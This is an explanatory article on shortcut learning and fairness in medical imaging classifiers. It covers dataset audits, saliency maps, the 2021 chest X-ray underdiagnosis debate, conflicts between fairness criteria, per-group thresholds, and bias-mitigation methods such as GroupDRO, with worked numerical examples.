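| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin type (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions were the greatest risks the audit found, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. The team had resized all the images to the same size before the audit, but networks could still recover most of the information about the original height and width.

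Networks could also partly recognise skin type, but its utility for predicting malignancy was zero, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis. A classifier can still do badly on dark skin if there are few images of it, so an audit for shortcuts can't replace testing by subgroup.

If half the images in a dataset were malignant, a binary marker with a utility of 0.052 would match the diagnosis about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To estimate the possible damage, the team inserted an artificial, fully visible marker into the images and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on these images and tested them twice, once with the marker related to the diagnosis as in training and once with that relationship completely reversed. When the marker's utility equalled that of the year or the image dimensions, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the reversed test.

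That is close to a worst case, because a real clinic is unlikely to reverse the relationship for every patient, and the year is harder to detect than an artificial marker. The figure is more useful as a warning that weak associations can matter than as a forecast for any particular hospital.

Some evidence also suggests that the ranking is informative. Pavlak and colleagues tested 36 combinations of artificial marker and strength of association, and detected the marker in 32. The other four involved slight image compression, which had a negligible effect on the classifiers. Among markers with the same utility, those that were easier to detect generally caused larger drops in AUC.

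### What the records leave out

G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues expect that it would have found shortcuts that others discovered by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays, but that would require the dataset to have a field for watermarks. It would have missed Mount Sinai's reversed images unless the records included the department or the machine. It also examines one attribute at a time, so it could miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination.

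A high ranking is a hypothesis about what a network might learn, so developers still need to test whether the finished model has learned it.

Some other checks don't need recorded attributes. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can't detect other kinds of shortcut, so a dataset that passes may still contain some. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes free software that screens large collections and flags images for people to inspect. Such screening might have revealed the reversed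 images sooner.

### Testing the finished model

The most familiar check is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method that gradually changes a reference image into the patient's X-ray and records how much each pixel affects the score along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows left over from published figures, and the edges of the image.

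A heat map can give reason to suspect that a model is recognising the hospital, but it can't rule this out, because it shows which pixels were important and not what the network found in them. In the pneumonia study, most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could rely on pixels inside the lungs and still be recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues themselves called heat maps inexact.

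Editing the image tests this more directly. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and almost none of those swaps had as large an effect. This shows that the network used the marker, at least for that pair of images.

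This approach can only test features that someone already suspects. To search more widely, the team trained a generative network to edit negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers' predictions usually changed to match, which suggests that the edits covered most of the features they relied on, but doesn't show how much each one contributed.

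Developers can also train a second version of the model that can't use the suspected feature. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which often depends on whether the patient can stand. The resulting classifier outperformed a standard one at an outside hospital, which suggests that the standard classifier had relied on beam direction.

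External validation, or testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, is still the most important check because it measures how well a model performs at a new hospital. In October 2026, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* reported average AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 for chest X-ray classifiers trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and tested on another hospital's data. Both were below the study's minimum of 0.75.

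But a drop in performance doesn't show what caused it. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that the AUC of a COVID-19 classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of patients from the same institution, so a change of hospital can't have caused the drop. A good external result doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because some also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the X-ray view and the patient's sex at new hospitals almost as easily as at the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, the classifier can keep using it and still perform well on the external data.

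### When a non-disease feature is legitimate

Some features that aren't signs of disease should still inform a diagnosis. In the skin dataset, age had a utility of 0.035, not far below that of the year of collection. A dermatologist would consider the patient's age but not the year of the photograph. The formulas can't separate the two cases, and Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and place on the body out of their list of concerns because these are clinically relevant.

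Whether a model should use an association depends partly on whether it will hold where hospitals use the system. Older people are at higher risk of skin cancer in most places, but the link between image width and cancer depends on which camera each clinic bought, and it disappears when a patient takes the photograph with a phone.

An association that holds across hospitals can also be of little use. Portable X-rays probably show more pneumonia at most hospitals, because the patients are sicker. A classifier that gives portable X-rays higher scores might perform well in external validation, but the doctor already knows that the patient is too ill to leave the bed. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence would be counting the patient's immobility twice.

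The problem is worse when the feature results from the doctor's own suspicion or treatment, as with chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung. Doctors often draw on the skin beside a lesion that worries them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a classifier that produced 40% more false positives when such markings were present. Such a score partly reflects the doctor's opinion, and it can't help a patient whose lesion nobody has yet found suspicious.

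Whether a feature is acceptable therefore depends on the task. A program that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays could reasonably move patients X-rayed at the bedside up the queue, but one used for a second opinion on pneumonia should base its output on the lungs. If developers want the program to use age or another patient characteristic, they can supply it as a separate input and document this, so that doctors know the score already takes it into account.

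## What a performance gap between patient groups shows

Unrepresentative data, wrong labels and shortcuts can make a classifier work worse for some patients than for others. Developers look for such gaps by scoring the classifier on each group separately. A gap alone doesn't show whether the classifier is unfair, because fair performance has several definitions and a gap can have several causes.

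### Five definitions of fair performance

Let Y be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not. Let Ŷ be 1 if the system flags the patient, R the patient's score and A the patient's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is then the share of ill patients in group a whom the system flags. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe the main criteria in similar notation:

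- *Equal sensitivity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group, so the system catches the same share of ill patients in each.
- *Equal false positive rate*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is the same for every group, so healthy people face the same risk of a false alarm.
- *Equal PPV*: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every group, so a flag is equally likely to be correct.
- *Equal calibration*: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same for every group at each score r, so a given score always means the same risk.
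- *Best result for the worst-off group*: developers choose the model with the highest minₐ M(a), where M(a) is a measure such as sensitivity in group a.

Under the last criterion, which doesn't require equality, a model that detects 88% of effusions in one group and 70% in another would rank above one that detects 65% in both.

The first two criteria together are called "equalised odds". *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) points out that when a system has both higher sensitivity and more false alarms in one group, which group is worse off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a collapsed lung, a missed case usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

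### Why the criteria conflict

A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in each of two patient groups satisfies equalised odds, but its positive predictive value still depends on how common the disease is in each group. That value is about 0.69 in a group where 20% of patients have the disease and about 0.32 where 5% have it, so about two in three positive results in the second group are wrong.

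Rearranging the formula for PPV shows why developers can't simply fix this:

false positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives. To reach a PPV of 0.69 in the second group with the same sensitivity, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 2%, compared with 10% in the first group.

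Calibration can conflict with equal sensitivity too. In this invented example, a network gives every patient a score of either 80% or 5%. Both scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The system flags everyone who scores 80%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 80% | 200, of whom 160 are ill | 40, of whom 32 are ill |
| Patients scoring 5% | 800, of whom 40 are ill | 960, of whom 48 are ill |
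| Prevalence | 20% | 8% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.9% |

The network treats people with the same risk alike, yet it misses 60% of the ill patients in group 2 and only 20% in group 1. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that a model that predicts as well as possible for every group is calibrated in each, but its sensitivity and false positive rate will usually differ between groups. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent the patients well.

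### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

The best-known dispute over such gaps began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues published in December 2021. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three (707,626 images). The networks' average AUC ranged from 0.805 to 0.859, at or near the best published results.

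The study focused on the "no finding" label, which applies when an X-ray has none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the network classifies as healthy. The team called the share of ill patients misclassified this way the underdiagnosis rate, which equals 1 minus the sensitivity for detecting any disease. They considered this error especially dangerous in triage, where a patient wrongly classified as healthy would wait longer for a doctor. They used one threshold for all patients in each dataset, chosen to maximise F1, and averaged the results of five training runs.

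In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

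In CheXpert, women and people aged 20 to 40 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study, describes the rate for women as only "slightly higher" than for men. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. But its test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, and the hospital that supplied the images selects patients for research.

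Performance can differ widely between age groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model on MIMIC-CXR and found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked how often the networks found disease in healthy patients. This error was generally less common in the groups whose illness was missed more often. Random noise should increase both errors, so the team concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these groups. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned, and perhaps amplified, doctors' tendency to underdiagnose the same patients.

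A different criterion gave nearly the opposite result. The team calculated how often patients whom the networks labelled healthy were actually ill, and this error was less common for women than for men and for younger people than for older ones. Fewer young patients are ill, so a "no finding" result is more likely to be correct for them, even if the network misses a larger share of those who are ill.

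### One threshold for young and old

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the experiment couldn't show whether the networks were biased. They did not claim that the networks were fair.

Their first argument concerned the single threshold. These are the shares of women in *CheXpert* with the "no finding" label:

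| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A network that learns this pattern will give younger women higher "no finding" scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will label more of them healthy, including more of those who are ill, and raise fewer false alarms of disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this combination of errors. Their result rules out random noise, but a shared threshold explains it as well as learned prejudice does.

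Pfohl and colleagues show that differences in prevalence don't create gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate if the disease looks the same in every group and the network can't tell the groups apart. But networks can infer a good deal about age, sex and race from a chest X-ray. The *CheXpert* figures explain the age gaps better than the racial ones, because they vary more by age than by race and the 2021 study measured racial gaps only in MIMIC-CXR.

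A second reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), argued that researchers must adjust for such factors before they attribute a performance gap to group membership. Suppose a network detects 90% of disease in patients over 40 and 70% in younger patients, regardless of race. If 80% of the ill patients in one racial group are over 40, compared with 50% in another, the network's sensitivity is 86% in the first group and 80% in the second. The six-point gap disappears when researchers compare patients of the same age.

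The hospital can also be a confounder. In the pooled test data from *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), all 552 Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. Comparing these two groups would largely mean comparing two hospitals.

A gap explained by age can still do harm, because the network misses more illness in young people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued in the original paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs. Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause, but they needed to know the cause to choose a remedy.

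### A test set that contains missed diagnoses

Second, they argued that the test labels may contain the same errors as the training labels, because the 2021 study split each dataset at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors miss 40 of them. The records then list 160 patients as ill and 840 as healthy.

| | Patients flagged | Measured sensitivity | Measured false positive rate | Ill patients missed |
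|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 200 | 100% | 40 of 840 (4.8%) | 0 |
| Model that copies the records | 160 | 100% | 0% | 40 of 200 (20%) |

If the records for a second group are correct, the perfect model's false positive rates differ by 4.8 percentage points between the two groups, while the model that copies the records has no gap.

Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the study's interpretation. The gaps are evidence of bias in the networks only if the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the networks couldn't have learned to underdiagnose from them. The text-mined "no finding" labels are also unreliable for reasons unrelated to any bias among doctors.

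This is a serious problem for the study, but missed diagnoses in the records can't explain the direction of its results, because in the example they make a perfect model appear to overdiagnose. The 2021 networks missed more of the *recorded* illness in the affected groups and raised fewer false alarms. A perfect model would produce that pattern only if the records wrongly listed healthy people as ill, an error text-mining programs often make. A network that had learned to underdiagnose would also produce it, and missed diagnoses in the test set would then make the harm look smaller than it was.

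Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters. According to *Diagnosis*, a news article in The Pathologist (Lee, 2022), they agreed with several points, including those on prevalence shift, the difficulty of training with biased data and the text-mined label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must address them before hospitals use such systems.

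### Same ranking, different errors

Lotfinia and colleagues tested the threshold explanation more widely in August 2026. They trained 117 simple classifiers for 13 chest X-ray findings on embeddings from nine public networks, and compared racial groups within each of two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC in either dataset. At the shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one dataset and 54 in the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

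The same contrast appeared in 299 other classifiers, including some built on networks that the team had pretrained on racially balanced data. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as one would expect if one group's scores were higher overall.

These false positives are false alarms, not the underdiagnosis that the 2021 study measured. But Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Sutariya and Petersen, who found that specificity for the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR differed significantly between racial groups, while AUC did not. For this label, lower specificity means more underdiagnosis.

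Together, these results make a shared threshold the most likely immediate cause of the racial gaps, although they don't show why the scores differ. They also can't rule out biased records, because both studies measured AUC against labels from those records.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The disease can also look different in different groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that is diagnosed later, when the disease is more advanced and looks more severe. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that when presentation differs, the disease may not be equally predictable in every group, so a performance gap alone is weak evidence of whether the algorithm is biased.

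The table lists the main causes, with evidence that would support each one.

| Cause | Supporting evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The groups differ in age or another factor | The gap shrinks when researchers compare similar patients | Resample or reweight the data, and improve results for the age group that does badly |
| The groups differ in prevalence | AUCs are similar but scores are higher in one group | Recalibrate the scores or thresholds |
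| The disease looks different | AUC is lower in one group even with carefully checked labels | Add examples or use a better test, and if late diagnosis is the cause, provide earlier access to scans |
| Doctors or software mislabelled one group | Experts who recheck a sample find more errors in that group | Relabel the training and test data |

A performance gap can have several causes at once, and the wrong remedy can do harm. If a group has less recorded disease because its members can't get a diagnosis, adjusting the network to the recorded prevalence would make it predict disease less often in people who already receive too little care. If the difference is biological, the same adjustment could make the predictions more accurate. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* therefore argues that every fairness measure and remedy rests on assumptions about causes, including ethical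 judgements about which causes are acceptable.

### Separate thresholds for each group

When a model has similar AUCs for two groups but gives one group higher scores, a hospital can reduce the performance gap by setting a different threshold for each group. This requires no retraining, and Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine thresholds by group before retraining a model. Bernhardt and colleagues also consider threshold adjustment a valid correction for population and prevalence shift.

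Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had considered separate thresholds and rejected them for several reasons:

- Small groups have too few patients for developers to set a threshold reliably.
- The number of thresholds multiplies with each characteristic. Four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96.
- The hospital must know each patient's group, and people may report their race differently at different times.
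- One threshold per group can equalise both sensitivity and the false positive rate only at a point where the groups' ROC curves cross. Otherwise, the system would have to make some decisions at random, which means deliberately worsening the results for one group.

Equalising only the underdiagnosis rate is easier, but it can create large gaps in false alarms. In the calibrated example above, the hospital could raise sensitivity in group 2 only by flagging people with a 5% risk, while clearing people in group 1 with the same risk. A patient in group 1 could reasonably call that unfair.

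Thresholds can also depend on how an image was taken rather than on the patient's identity. Lotfinia and colleagues describe work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The hospital already knows which view was taken, and a threshold based on it doesn't treat two patients differently because of their race.

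Separate thresholds are easiest to defend when experts have checked the labels and the difference between groups is a consistent shift in scores, as can happen with age or X-ray view. Thresholds based on race are much harder to defend, because race is often recorded inconsistently and may stand in for another cause that the hospital could address directly.

Better thresholds also can't make up for a model that recognises a disease poorly. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham and Nguyen (2026) found that changing the thresholds for rare chest findings helped the worst-off groups by sex, age, race and insurance, but only reduced the share of missed cases from 86.6% to 74.1%.

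### What counts as a group, and as a significant gap

Measuring a gap requires deciding which patients belong to which group. The radiologist Paul Yi and colleagues reviewed the difficulties of doing this in *Radiology* in May 2025, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarised their article in *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025). In an earlier study, Yi's team found that only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity.

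Datasets that do record such characteristics often define them differently. Yi and colleagues warn against merging sex with gender, or race with ethnicity. Of the datasets that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 record the sex that patients reported, while CheXpert records the sex that clinicians assigned. Recorded race can also vary within one patient's records. For MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues used the race that appeared most often across each patient's hospital admissions.

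Broad demographic categories can hide performance gaps. "Asian", for example, includes both Korean and Indian patients, and RSNA reports that underdiagnosis often differed more within broad racial groups than between them. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*, describing the article by Yi and colleagues, notes that racial categories may not mean the same thing in another society and that biracial patients may not fit any single one. Carey's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* quotes Yi and colleagues as saying that "demographic categories are fluid". They still recommend recording more demographic characteristics, along with possible confounders such as X-ray view, hospital site and scanner model.

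Yi and colleagues found no consensus on how large a gap must be to count as "significant" bias. A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, which depends heavily on the number of patients. Clinical significance depends on whether the gap changes what happens to patients. In a very large test set, a difference of half a percentage point in sensitivity may be statistically significant but barely affect care. A difference of ten points, which would be clinically important if it were real, may not be statistically significant in a small group.

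The size of a gap also depends on the threshold, so Yi and colleagues want researchers and vendors to publish the thresholds they use. How much a gap matters depends on what the hospital does with flagged X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues found a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays at one hospital. That gap would matter little if a flag only moved an X-ray up the reading queue, but if every flag led to a CT scan, one group would undergo many more unnecessary scans than another.

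## Training methods meant to make models fair

If a classifier works worse for some patients, developers can try to correct this during training. Some methods give those patients more weight. Others try to stop the network from recognising age, sex or race, which is hard because medical images contain more of this information than radiologists had assumed.

### Reading race from scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance remained high at other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify a patient's race from these images.

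Because the researchers defined race as a social category, they had reason to suspect that the networks had recognised something else that differs between groups. They tested this by trying to predict race from each possible factor without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
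| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these predicted race as well as the images did. Bone density didn't explain the result either, since the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95 after the team dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site could still predict race. In most cases, one ninth of the X-ray was enough to predict it. Heavy blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but it would also make the image unusable for diagnosis.

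Gichoya and colleagues did not identify which features the networks used, and their result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well between institutions and seemed to depend on other differences between the racial groups.

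### Encoding race and using it

A network may encode race without using it to diagnose disease. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new last layer to predict race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, which they considered highly concerning.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* also ran this test on control networks. On *CheXpert*, the AUC for predicting race was 0.78 to 0.80 with a network trained to detect disease, 0.77 to 0.79 with one trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with one that had random weights. The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. A positive result is therefore weak evidence that a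 model uses race, though a negative result would suggest that it doesn't.

The study proposed three further checks:

- Resample the test set so that the racial groups have similar ages and disease rates, and see whether the performance gap remains.
- Train a second network to predict disease, sex and race together, to see what strong encoding of these attributes looks like.
- Plot the embeddings, and see whether the direction that separates racial groups also separates ill patients from healthy ones. If it doesn't, the last layer can ignore race.

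On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the network labelled 25% of ill Black patients as healthy. On the resampled test set, this fell to 21%, close to the 20% target for all patients. Resampling did less to reduce the gap for effusion. In the resampled CheXpert test set, sensitivity was 72% for Black patients and 78% for white patients.

The plots showed no obvious alignment between race and disease, although statistical tests showed that the distribution of effusion scores differed for Black patients. The study found no strong evidence that the network used race, but it cautioned that visual inspection can miss weak links. The remaining gap could also come from label errors, which resampling can't correct.

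### What each method changes

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training images, so a small group has little influence on the result. *Resampling* draws images so that each group makes up an equal share of every training batch. *Reweighting* counts errors in small groups more heavily, which has a similar effect.

*GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

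min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and ℓ is the loss, or error, on an image x with label y. In practice, the software keeps giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

Suppose group A has 900 patients and an average loss of 0.20, and group B has 100 patients and an average loss of 0.60. A change to the network would raise group A's loss to 0.30 and lower group B's to 0.50.

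| Method | Quantity it minimises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average over patients | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Resampling | Average over groups | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GroupDRO | Loss of the worst group | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training would reject the change, resampling would be indifferent, and GroupDRO would accept it.

GroupDRO also needs a loss that can be averaged over individual patients. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) used it to train models that outline the heart on MRI, so it had to drop the part of its usual loss that measures overlap across a whole batch.

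*Adversarial training* adds a second network that is trained to predict the attribute from the embeddings. The main network learns to detect disease while preventing the second from predicting the attribute accurately. If the attribute is related to the disease, this can also remove useful diagnostic information. Banerjee and colleagues doubted that this method would work for race, since they could not isolate information about race in any part of the image.

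*Last-layer retraining* refits only the network's last layer, using data balanced by group, and freezes the rest. It takes little compute, but it can help only if the embeddings already contain the necessary signs of disease.

All these methods require developers to know which group each patient in the training data belongs to. Some newer methods don't need this information for training, but many of them still need it for tuning.

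### Fair models at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such corrections still work when a model is used at another hospital. It covered radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology but concentrated on six chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

The team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR alone, one for each combination of four labels (no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, two kinds of adversarial training and a general technique that averages the network's weights over time.

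The team defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the network missed. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Gaps tended to be larger in networks whose embeddings encoded more information about the attribute that defined the groups, such as age or sex. This correlation was 0.82 for age gaps on the "no finding" label and 0.59 for sex gaps on pneumothorax.

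This correlation doesn't prove that the networks used age or sex as a shortcut. The team measured encoding with the same frozen-network test that gives positive results even for networks trained on photographs. A shared threshold could also produce the correlation, as in the dispute over underdiagnosis.

On held-out MIMIC-CXR images, ordinary networks for detecting cardiomegaly had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUC. But for "no finding", fairer networks had larger differences in calibration between groups, as expected from the conflict between fairness criteria, and lower F1 scores.

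Networks with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR generally kept a high AUC at new hospitals, but the fairest often did not stay the fairest. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap at new hospitals was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

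Fairness can disappear because a move affects groups unequally:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error)

One network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as "no finding" at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap between them grew to 3.2 points.

Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the new hospital, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing one using only the original data. They first discarded networks whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. They then compared each rule's choice with the fairest possible choice across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the network whose embeddings contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps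 at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best.

This is a reasonable rule to try, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-values make it look. One of them is about 10⁻⁹⁴, apparently because the test treated 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 results as separate evidence. *CheXpert* was also the only outside dataset that recorded race. The rule doesn't suit every attribute. Yang and colleagues note, for example, that sex affects breast cancer risk, and a model should be able to take that into account.

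### Levelling down

A performance gap between groups can also close because the better-served group gets worse results, which is known as levelling down. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with an effusion, and a model detects 90 of the effusions in one group and 80 in the other. If retraining lowers the first figure to 80 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap closes, but the model misses ten more effusions in the first group and finds no more in the second.

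| Model | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| Levelled down | 76 | 75 | 1 | 49 |
| Better for both | 92 | 80 | 12 | 28 |

A developer who looks only at the gap between the groups would choose the levelled-down model, even though it misses 14 more patients in group A and helps nobody in group B. A program that never flags anyone would also have no gap, because it would miss every patient in both groups.

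Training a model to narrow the performance gap between patient groups can make it perform worse for the group it already serves less well. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested a method that penalises gaps during training on HAM10000, a public collection of skin images. The difference in AUC between younger and older patients shrank from 0.041 to 0.031, but the AUC of the worse-served group fell from 0.847 to 0.826.

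The ethical objection is that making care worse for some patients without helping anyone else violates beneficence and non-maleficence. A defender of equality can accept this and still think the original 15-point gap is unjust, because inequality can be bad in one respect without outweighing every other consideration.

The gap itself also matters for practical reasons. If a hospital uses flags to decide which scans to read first, every flagged patient in group A pushes others back in the queue. Group A's advantage then comes partly at group B's expense, so reducing it would not be a pure loss. A gap may also add to disadvantages that group B already faces, such as longer waits for a scan, and give its members reason to distrust the hospital. These are good reasons to spend more on improving results for group B, and perhaps to accept a small loss in group A if group B gains from it, but they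 don't justify missing 14 more patients for no benefit.

One alternative is to require a minimum sensitivity, say 80%, for every group. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) consider such a minimum more clinically relevant than equal sensitivity. Their method trains several classifiers on different parts of a small dataset, adjusts each one to meet the minimum on images held out from its training, and takes a majority vote.

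It is hard to confirm that a model meets the floor when a group is small. To be reasonably sure that sensitivity will exceed k on a new test set, developers need a validation sensitivity of at least:

p = k + z × √[k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here m and n are the numbers of ill patients from the group in the validation and test sets, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a floor of 80% with 50 ill patients in each set, the model would need to detect about 93% of those in the validation set. With 500 in each set, 84% would be enough.

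### Do the methods beat ordinary training?

Tan and colleagues, whose study appeared in February 2026, built the objection to levelling down into their benchmark. A method meets their "no harm" condition if no group's expected error is higher than with ordinary training:

error of new model in group a ≤ error of ordinary model in group a, for every group a

They compared 13 methods on seven image datasets and also carefully tuned the ordinary networks. Only two of the datasets were medical, and both consisted of skin images. The table gives the AUC of the group with the lower score and the gap between groups. They defined the groups by age in HAM10000 and by skin tone in Fitzpatrick17k.

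| Method | HAM10000: AUC, gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.847, 0.041 | 0.884, 0.029 |
| Resampling | 0.848, 0.035 | 0.890, 0.036 |
| GroupDRO | 0.840, 0.050 | 0.901, 0.019 |
| Adversarial training | 0.817, 0.062 | 0.897, 0.029 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.825, 0.053 | 0.886, 0.029 |
| Random image changes | 0.847, 0.050 | 0.902, 0.025 |

GroupDRO helped on Fitzpatrick17k but made things worse on HAM10000. It reduced performance for both groups in five of the seven test sets. Tan and colleagues concluded that most fairness methods don't reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary network.

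RandAugment, which makes random changes to the training images and was not designed for fairness, was the most dependable method. It met the no-harm condition on all seven test sets. On HAM10000, however, the gap between the groups widened from 0.041 to 0.050 because only the better-served group improved. A method can therefore avoid harm without reducing inequality, and developers should report on both.

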